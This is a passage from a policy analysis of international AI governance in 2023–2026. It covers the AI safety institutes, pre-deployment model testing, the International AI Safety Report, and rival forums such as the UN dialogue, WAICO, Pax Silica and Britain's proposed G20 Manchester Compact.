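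Fining a company for breaking its own framework may also encourage it to promise less. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what would count as a violation under the Californian law. A company's lawyers can reduce the risk of a fine by replacing "we will" with "we may", which would make the framework less useful to everyone outside the company.

Britain and South Korea have the best claim to have gained a voice through the commitments. They set the agenda, and several companies then published policies they had not had before, which is the last step on the five-step scale from being present to changing conduct. It is harder to show that these policies changed which models the companies built or released. The best-known case of restraint is Anthropic's decision in 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos from the public, but Anthropic had its policy before either summit. The EU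 and California have more power over the developers than Britain or South Korea, but it comes from their markets and laws. Most of the other governments at Seoul were present when the hosts announced the commitments, and nothing in the public record shows that they helped write them.

### How the safety institutes began

Britain's institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023 and the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit that November. The United States announced its own institute the same week, and Japan followed in February 2024.

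*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) explains that AI safety institutes test models and help to develop standards but have no power to regulate. It counts seven jurisdictions that had an institute or something similar by October 2024. Britain had committed about £100 million up to 2030, the American institute had $10 million for 2024 and 2025, and Canada had set aside 50 million Canadian dollars.

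The summit only partly explains the British institute, because the taskforce came first. If TIME's account of the May 2023 Downing Street meeting is right, Rishi Sunak also obtained the developers' first promises of access to their models before he announced a summit. Britain would quite likely have had a testing body without the summit, though perhaps one more concerned with building British models.

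The summit's influence on other governments seems greater. Araujo and colleagues found that the process leading up to Bletchley had heavily influenced the American and Japanese institutes as well as the British one. The EU, by contrast, had begun designing an institution to govern AI in 2021 and would have created its AI Office without any summit. The office has far more power than the institutes because it enforces the AI Act.

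### Testing models before release

The testing agreement from the second day at Bletchley, which the UK government published as a chair's statement, gave the leading role to governments of countries with AI developers. These governments would ensure that outside experts tested the models built in their countries, and would work with other governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". A government without technical staff had little to offer under those terms.

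The statement does not name any model, set a date for access or specify the consequences if a model fails a test. Those gaps soon mattered. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four major developers that had agreed to pre-release testing had yet to give the British institute access. Google's late delivery of Gemini 2.5 Pro a year later shows that the problem persisted.

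Access did improve as the AI Security Institute proved that it could use it. Ritchie and colleagues quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that he would once have expected a government testing body to go badly wrong, but that this one "moves as quickly as a tech startup". In its first two years, the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It looked for abilities that could help people carry out cyber attacks or make chemical and biological weapons.

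The AI Security Institute's most striking success was its testing of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model continued the steady improvement of earlier models in capture-the-flag challenges, where a model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. It improved significantly in simulated attacks that require many steps in a row. Anthropic later gave the institute a newer version, which became the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, the simulated networks it uses for these attacks. The institute calls this work "pre-deployment testing".

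Britain got this access without any legal authority over Anthropic. Anthropic changed its conduct by letting foreign experts test a model, so Britain seems to have reached the fifth step here. Anthropic had its own reasons to want expert testers, but it could have used American officials and private firms, and it probably would not have chosen a British government body if Britain had not built a good one.

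Money and skilled staff explain this success better than the summit does. Many governments attended Bletchley and signed the same declaration without getting the same access. Britain had been paying for the work for three years, which matters to any finance ministry that wants a similar result. Even then, Anthropic decided whether and when to release the model, and the American order of June 2026 showed that Washington could cut off foreign access at any time.

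### New names and new partners

The network that leaders had called for at Seoul became the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not a member. Araujo and colleagues found that a Chinese AI Safety Network existed but had only weak links to the government.

Politics then changed the two largest institutes. When Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, it said the institute would focus on crime and national security, not bias or freedom of speech. The change was smaller than it sounded, because the institute had focused on weapons and cyber attacks from the start. It still studies whether people can keep control of AI systems.

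The American change went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned its institute, created in the week of the Bletchley summit, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new centre still tests models for dangers to national security, but the department also told it to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, which sets it against some of the governments that attended the summit. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name as well.

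British officials have meanwhile been making agreements with one country at a time. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute announced a partnership with its Australian counterpart to share research findings and good practice in testing, and the following month it announced a joint statement with Germany. The partnership may be the easiest way for Australia to learn about frontier models, since its experts can benefit from British research without persuading every developer to deal with them directly. But the developers may limit what Britain can pass on. Australia gains information and a chance to suggest what Britain should test, which is closer to the second step, speaking, than to changing what a developer does.

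### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report that Yoshua Bengio chairs also dates from Bletchley. According to the UK government's *“State of the Science” Report* (2023), the governments there wanted it to be independent and international, and to give them a shared understanding of frontier AI's capabilities and dangers.

An interim edition appeared in time for the Seoul summit in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before Paris, and the second in February 2026, shortly before New Delhi. More than 100 experts contribute, and over 30 countries and international organisations have nominated people to a panel that advises the writers. The senior advisers for the 2026 edition include Stuart Russell from the United States, Andrew Yao from China and Alvaro Soto from Chile. Staff from Britain's institute and from Mila, the Canadian research institute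 that Bengio founded, run the secretariat, so Britain has kept a part in the project long after hosting its summit.

The report summarises research without making recommendations, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about policy to support it. Chatham House argues that scientist-led work like this can make AI less political and build trust between rival countries.

That argument looks weaker since the United States declined to back the 2026 edition, as Chatham House itself noted. At Seoul less than two years earlier, governments had resolved to support future editions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, and the United States signed the ministers' statement. The 2026 report still appeared, and American scientists still worked on it. But a diplomat who cites it to an American official can no longer say that the official's government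 supports it.

Without the Bletchley summit, governments would probably have waited longer for a joint assessment. The United Nations has since set up its own scientific panel, which published its preliminary report only in July 2026, more than two years after Bengio's interim edition. In the meantime, researchers and companies would have kept publishing their own surveys of AI risks, but governments would have had no part in them and could more easily have dismissed them as the view of one laboratory or campaign.

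The report gives governments without a frontier developer a modest way to take part. Their nominees can comment on drafts and point out missing evidence, which brings them to the third step, helping to draft. There is no clear case of a developer changing a model because of the report. But an official in Santiago or Nairobi who has never been inside an AI company can use the report to learn which tests exist and where they fail, and can then ask a developer for a specific one.

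## Other places where governments negotiate over AI

Governments can also seek a voice in AI policy between AI summits. Between 15 June and 20 July 2026, they discussed AI at the G7 in France, at an American supply-chain summit in Washington, at a United Nations dialogue in Geneva, and in Shanghai, where China launched a new international organisation. Britain, which started the AI summits, now wants to negotiate its next AI agreement through the G20.

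### Forum shopping and the regime complex

Forum shopping means choosing the international body whose members and rules best suit one's aims. A government that wants AI developers to warn foreign regulators about serious incidents, for example, needs a forum that includes the United States, because most of the leading developers are there. It also needs a chair who will put incidents on the agenda, and it has to know whether one reluctant member can block the text. A forum with a friendly chair but no American delegation might adopt the government's exact wording, and American developers would still feel no pressure to comply.

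Governments can choose where to negotiate only when several bodies deal with the same subject and none of them can overrule the others. In a 2004 study of the rules on plant genes, the legal scholar Kal Raustiala and the political scientist David Victor called this arrangement a regime complex. A UN agreement had treated seeds as the common heritage of humanity, a later treaty on biodiversity gave each state rights over its own plants, and trade rules required countries to protect new varieties through patents or something similar. Nobody had the authority to decide which principle took priority, so each government argued its case where it expected the most support.

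AI now has a regime complex too, meaning a set of overlapping forums with no hierarchy among them. The UN has more members than any other forum that deals with AI, but it can't overrule the G7 or an AI summit. Governments can also move between forums more easily than they could when negotiating over seeds. Most texts on AI are non-binding, so a government can endorse conflicting principles in different forums without breaking any law.

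Choosing a forum is a strategic decision because the forum partly determines which issues governments discuss. At a supply-chain summit they will mostly talk about chips and minerals, while at the UN they will talk about fairness between rich and poor countries. Governments also notice which forums others join. According to *ASEAN hedges with Pax Silica* (Simanjuntak, 2026), Southeast Asian governments see joining the American supply-chain initiative as a visible bet on Washington as well as a way to get something from it.

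That summer, the United States showed that it preferred the supply-chain summit to the UN dialogue. The State Department hosted the summit in June. Ten days later, a senior adviser from the White House science office spoke for the United States at the UN dialogue. Tanner and colleagues describe this as working-level participation.

| Forum | Convener | Members or participants | Main subject | Result in 2026 |
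|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 summit, Évian, 15–17 June | France | Seven countries and the EU, with five guest countries | For AI: child safety, supply chains, infrastructure | Nine declarations, not all on AI |
| Pax Silica summit, Washington, 25–26 June | United States | 24 signatories | Supplies of chips and minerals | A joint statement on AI from 35 governments |
| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, 6–7 July | UN General Assembly | 193 states invited, 163 attended | Opportunities, unequal access, safety, human oversight | A summary by the co-chairs |
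| World AI Cooperation Organization, Shanghai, 16 July | China | 29 founding signatories, 38 by November | Help for developing countries | A new organisation |
| G20 innovation ministers, North Carolina, September | United States | G20 members | Innovation and the use of AI | The "Carolina Principles" |

### The United Nations dialogue and its scientific panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance after its members agreed to one in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on technology. Tanner and colleagues call the July session the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states. All 193 could take part, but 30 did not attend.

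Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, their countries' UN ambassadors, co-chaired the dialogue. Countries of that size have not hosted an AI summit, so the UN gave them a share of the chair's power, which at the summits has so far gone only to richer or larger states.

Six months of consultations before the session drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments gave top priority to capacity-building, which means training people and building the infrastructure and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. These results cover only those who chose to respond, so they are not a representative survey of opinion. The split is unsurprising, though, because a minister whose country has hardly any computing power deals with that shortage every day, while a researcher or campaigner abroad may be thinking about what the next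 model could do.

The two priorities overlap more than the rankings suggest. In a preliminary report that governments received at the session, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI argued that the divide between countries comes from unequal ability to influence how AI develops, as well as unequal access to it. If so, capacity-building could help a government gain a voice. For instance, if Kenya trained a team to test models in Swahili, its officials would know what to ask the developers to fix.

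Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. They decided not to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Tanner and colleagues published unattributed remarks from a closed expert discussion on 23 July. Participants thought the panel's report and the International AI Safety Report had helped different forums converge on the same list of risks, including job losses and biological threats.

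Some participants saw the dialogue as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to influence AI governance, while others found it abstract. Its future is uncertain. The panel has a three-year term, but the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

### The G7 at Évian

Far fewer governments took part in the G7 summit at Évian, but AI company executives joined them. Tanner and colleagues call the companies' invitation unprecedented for the G7 and trace it to France's approach at the Paris AI summit.

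The leaders' most specific requests to developers concerned children. They wanted companies to design AI systems with safety in mind from the start and adapt them to the user's age, for example by having chatbots speak differently to a child. These requests are narrower than a demand for safe AI, but a parent or regulator could check whether a company had met them. The leaders also agreed to coordinate action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

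In May, G7 ministers updated the system companies use to report how they follow the Hiroshima code of conduct for advanced AI, but the leaders' texts in June did not mention it. A government that had spent three years promoting the Hiroshima process would have had to look elsewhere for support.

Small states found another way to reach executives that summer. On 2 July, Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, which has about 44 members and is backed by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Its members include the leaders of Estonia, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo, as well as Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The commission gave Togo regular contact with people it would otherwise struggle to meet. Togo's president could raise the testing of frontier models with Clark, but the commission's stated priority is the 2.2 billion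 people who are still offline.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025. Its founding agreement places its headquarters in Shanghai. The original 29 signatories included 12 Asian and 10 African countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and officials were still working to get it running, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程，已有 38 国作为创始成员国加入* (2026).

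China's president, Xi Jinping, presented WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South". He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. If China divided them equally among the other 37 founding members, each would get about 27 a year. That would make little difference to Brazil, but it might double or triple the number of AI specialists in Lesotho's government. China also plans to set up centres to help other regions apply AI, and to widen access to Mazu, its AI system for warning of dangerous weather.

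These offers match what governments asked for in the UN consultations, but they do much less for a government that wants to influence frontier AI. Starr (2026), in *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*, notes that Brazil, Malaysia and Russia were the only founders besides China in the top 30 of a global AI index, and none of the three ranked above 24th. China is the only founder with leading developers to regulate. Members could use WAICO to raise problems with Chinese models, which many of their companies already use, but China started and hosts the organisation.

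China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as an attempt to shape AI governance outside the UN system. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, still attended the signing. He may have wanted to stay close to a rival forum rather than leave it to China, but his attendance also made WAICO look more respectable.

At the closed discussion in July, speakers said that WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments, and that few African countries took part. The criticism about African participation is fair only relative to the whole continent. Most African governments had stayed out, but the ten that were founders made up more than a third of the original membership. The criticism about commitments is stronger, since China has probably done more for other countries' AI capacity by releasing open-weight models, which they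 can use without joining anything, than through WAICO.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on securing supplies of minerals, chips and other things AI needs. ITIF's *Pax Silica timeline* (2026) lists the seven original signatories as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The group had grown to 24 signatories (23 countries and the EU) after the June summit and 25 by August. Taiwan endorsed the principles separately.

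At the June summit, 35 governments also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They supported "pro-innovation regulation" and planned to work together on energy, minerals, data centres and AI exports. The statement does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind Pax Silica, has called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" and prefers "innovation sovereignty". Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* reports that he was rejecting an idea promoted through the UN's Global Digital Compact. A government that signs both the UN compact and the Pax Silica texts has therefore accepted two quite different accounts of how to become less vulnerable.

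Some members are getting concrete benefits. The Philippines is getting a 4,000-acre industrial zone, although protesters in Manila objected that foreign companies would control the country's minerals. American officials plan to award three grants of up to $50 million each for a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a trial in Panama's ports. The maximum total of $150 million is small for an initiative meant to secure the world's AI supply chain.

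In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean defends the initiative but acknowledges the criticism that it is non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in its membership, since it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

Membership in Pax Silica did not protect anyone's access to American models. Britain and Japan had signed in December, but the Commerce Department's order of 12 June against Anthropic cut off their citizens along with all other foreigners. Ten new partners joined while that order was still in force, and some may have hoped membership would help them next time. India, which had joined in February, asked Washington for reassurance that the cutoff would not happen again. But the Pax Silica declaration creates no legal duty to consult its signatories.

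In November, officials from ten of the countries signed another text on protecting sensitive AI technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the seven original members plus India, Qatar and the UAE. A smaller group had begun to form within the larger one, much as happened on the second day at Bletchley.

### Kazakhstan joins both

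Hedging means keeping up ties with rival powers to avoid depending on either. In July 2026, Kazakhstan was the only country that belonged to both WAICO and Pax Silica. It joined Pax Silica, the American initiative, at the June summit. Three weeks later, its deputy prime minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

Kazakhstan has good reasons to belong to both WAICO and Pax Silica. It borders China and Russia and can't safely ignore either. It also has large mineral deposits, which American officials want to bring into their supply chain, and selling to more than one buyer usually gets a better price. Through WAICO it can ask for Chinese training and technology, and through Pax Silica it can seek American investment. Neither group excluded it for belonging to the other, so joining both seems to have required little beyond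 its officials' time.

Ten countries signed the November text on sensitive technology, but Kazakhstan did not. American officials might reasonably hesitate to share with a WAICO member plans for protecting AI from China, but we can't conclude that Washington was punishing Kazakhstan, because Germany, the Netherlands and the EU did not sign either. Kazakhstan's absence does show a limit to hedging, since a government can belong to both groups and still miss the more selective meetings inside one of them.

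Other governments hedge without joining both groups. Malaysia and Cambodia signed trade agreements with the United States in October 2025, and Indonesia signed one in February 2026, all with provisions on critical minerals. All three countries then became founding members of WAICO. Indonesia's economic minister, Airlangga Hartarto, said WAICO membership was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica, because the two groups had different priorities. Kenya and Brazil were guests at the G7 in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July.

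Singapore made the opposite choice from Indonesia, for similar reasons. It trades heavily with China but lets American forces use its bases, and it joined only the American group, Pax Silica. In a 2026 survey, 66.3% of Singaporean respondents said they would choose China over the United States if they had to, up from 47.1% a year earlier. Simanjuntak thinks signing Pax Silica let the government avoid aligning too closely with China without giving up much.

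None of this has yet given these countries evident influence over frontier AI. Hedging mainly helps a government keep getting technology if relations with one supplier go wrong, so it is closer to exit than to voice.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, will host the leaders in Manchester that November. Speaking to a committee of MPs on 30 November 2026, Burnham said that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement, in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four elements, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

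- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The second and third elements could become firm rules. Governments could set a deadline for reporting incidents, as California already has, or require companies to give outside experts access to a model before release. The first is harder, because researchers do not yet know how to ensure that an advanced system does what people want. The fourth is too broad to check without more detail. Burnham has promised more detail in the proposed international standards that Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish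 before the G20's next meeting in Miami.

Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. This help could be more useful than a sentence in a declaration to a government without its own testers. The British budget included £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The government has not said how much is for testing, or how many foreign governments the institute could help.

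#### An honest broker

Burnham first set out the G20 plan in September, on his way to the UN General Assembly and his first meeting as prime minister with President Trump. He called Britain an "honest broker" because of its relations with the EU, the United States and China, and its AI Security Institute's expertise (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

The claim about expertise is easy to accept, but the claim about good relations with all three powers is weaker for China, whose diplomats could fairly question Britain's neutrality. Britain helped found Pax Silica, which Simanjuntak describes as an effort to reduce dependence on a coercive power that is heavily implied to be China. Two months after Burnham's remark, a British official also signed the San Francisco text on protecting AI technology.

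Britain can still be useful without being neutral. It persuaded China to attend the Bletchley summit in 2023 while removing Huawei's equipment from its own networks. China may accept a go-between close to Washington if it thinks Washington will listen. Trump has acknowledged some risks from AI but called warnings about an existential threat a "HOAX", so Burnham might do better to begin with incident reports or cyber attacks than with human extinction.

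#### The G20's statement on sovereignty

The G20 had already taken a position that will make Burnham's task harder. On 2 September 2026, its innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, with the United States as chair. In their statement (G20, 2026), they asked each government to set its own policies and to "preserve national sovereignty" over new technologies. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said all 20 countries had agreed to it, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who had rejected global governance of AI seven months earlier in New Delhi, announced the result with Lutnick.

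The ministers also agreed that consumers would decide, through free competition, which AI models best met their needs. Competition may reward a more accurate chatbot, but it does little for people whose hospital is attacked by someone using an AI model, because they didn't choose that model. The statement covers skills, copyright, standards and supply chains, but not the reporting of AI incidents or independent checks on developers.

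The sovereignty sentence is non-binding and ends by allowing members to engage in international discussions, so it does not rule out the Manchester Compact. Britain could propose that every G20 country adopt the same reporting rules through its own parliament. Each country would keep its sovereignty, and developers would face similar demands across the G20. But any government that dislikes the compact can now object by quoting a text that Britain agreed to.

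The G20 normally works by consensus, so the United States or China could block an agreement. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable as obstacles. Its headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing". Britain could publish a text with only the governments that agreed, as hosts of the AI summits do, but without the United States and China the text would cover few frontier developers.

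#### Why the G20 and not an AI summit

Koopman (2026) reported in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* that Burnham cited Britain's diplomatic ties, its testing institute and the speed at which AI is advancing as reasons for Britain to lead, and argued that governments rather than companies must make the biggest decisions about AI. He did not explain in the September remarks or the November announcement why he prefers the G20 to the AI summits, and the announcement does not mention the summits.

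The choice of venue affects which governments get a say. The G20's members are 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. They include five of WAICO's 29 original founders (China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa) and eight of the countries in Pax Silica, so the G20 brings the two camps together better than either camp's own group does. But Singapore, Kenya, Rwanda, the UAE and Switzerland are not members, even though Switzerland will host the Geneva AI summit five months before G20 leaders meet in Manchester. These governments signed declarations at the AI summits in their own names, but at the G20 they would have to be invited or rely on someone else to represent them.

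Britain also intends to seek an international agreement before passing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This will make negotiations awkward. Britain could already require Google DeepMind to report incidents in its London laboratories, so other governments may ask why they should accept a rule that Britain has not tried at home.

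### Whether more forums help small states

Estonia, with about 1.4 million people, shows what a small state can do with several forums. Its ambassador co-chaired the UN dialogue, its leader joined the commission with Nvidia and Anthropic, and it became an observer in Pax Silica. Its foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, said in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *the Pax Silica agreement is an opportunity to advance technology* (2026) that as a digital nation Estonia had to keep pace with a new era in the global economy. With only one forum, Estonia would have had one chance to be heard and would probably not have chaired it.

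Rivalry between the countries that convene these forums can also help the governments they want to attract. China is offering training places and the United States is offering investment, and each has more reason to be generous because the other is recruiting too. A government whose request is ignored in one forum can raise it in another.

However, governments need enough staff to use all of these forums. In the second week of July, the UN dialogue, the AI for Good summit and a third UN technology forum overlapped in Geneva, and the Shanghai conference opened a week later. Estonia has an unusually digital government and experienced diplomats, but a ministry with two AI specialists would have had to skip some of these meetings or send someone who could read out a speech and was unable to negotiate. More forums therefore help small states most when they already have some expertise.

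The opposing claim is that having many forums favors the great powers, because they can use whichever one they control. The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti and the political scientist George Downs made a general version of this argument in 2007. They thought powerful states benefited from having many narrow institutions, because weaker states struggled to coordinate across them and a powerful state could leave any that began to work against its interests.

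AI diplomacy offers plenty of support for this argument. The United States sent an adviser to the UN dialogue, where every country had a seat, but put more effort into Pax Silica, a group it had created. China attended the dialogue but also built its own organisation, WAICO. In both groups, the convener had settled the subject before most of the members joined. The experts at the July discussion worried that the two groups together would encourage everyone to see AI governance as a contest between two camps.

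But the great powers don't always get their way. India leads many of the Global South's campaigns, yet it stayed out of WAICO at its launch. Nine of the eleven members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, had not joined Pax Silica by the June summit. A single forum would not force the great powers to cooperate either, as the United States showed when it refused to sign in Paris. With several forums, a great power can walk away from one more easily because it can announce an agreement in another. I expect small states to gain more chances to speak and help with drafting, but hardly any more power over developers unless they use those chances together.

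Simanjuntak suggests that if more ASEAN members joined Pax Silica and negotiated as a bloc, they could, for example, seek advance notice before Washington restricts their access to frontier models. Advance notice of Washington's June order would have given hospitals and companies time to prepare. ASEAN finished negotiating a shared agreement on digital trade in May 2026, which could give its members common standards to bargain from. Simanjuntak still thinks joint negotiation is unlikely, because several members have already made their own deals with Washington. Indonesia and the Philippines supply most of the region's critical minerals, so they would bring the most leverage to a joint negotiation, but they also have the most to gain from bargaining alone.
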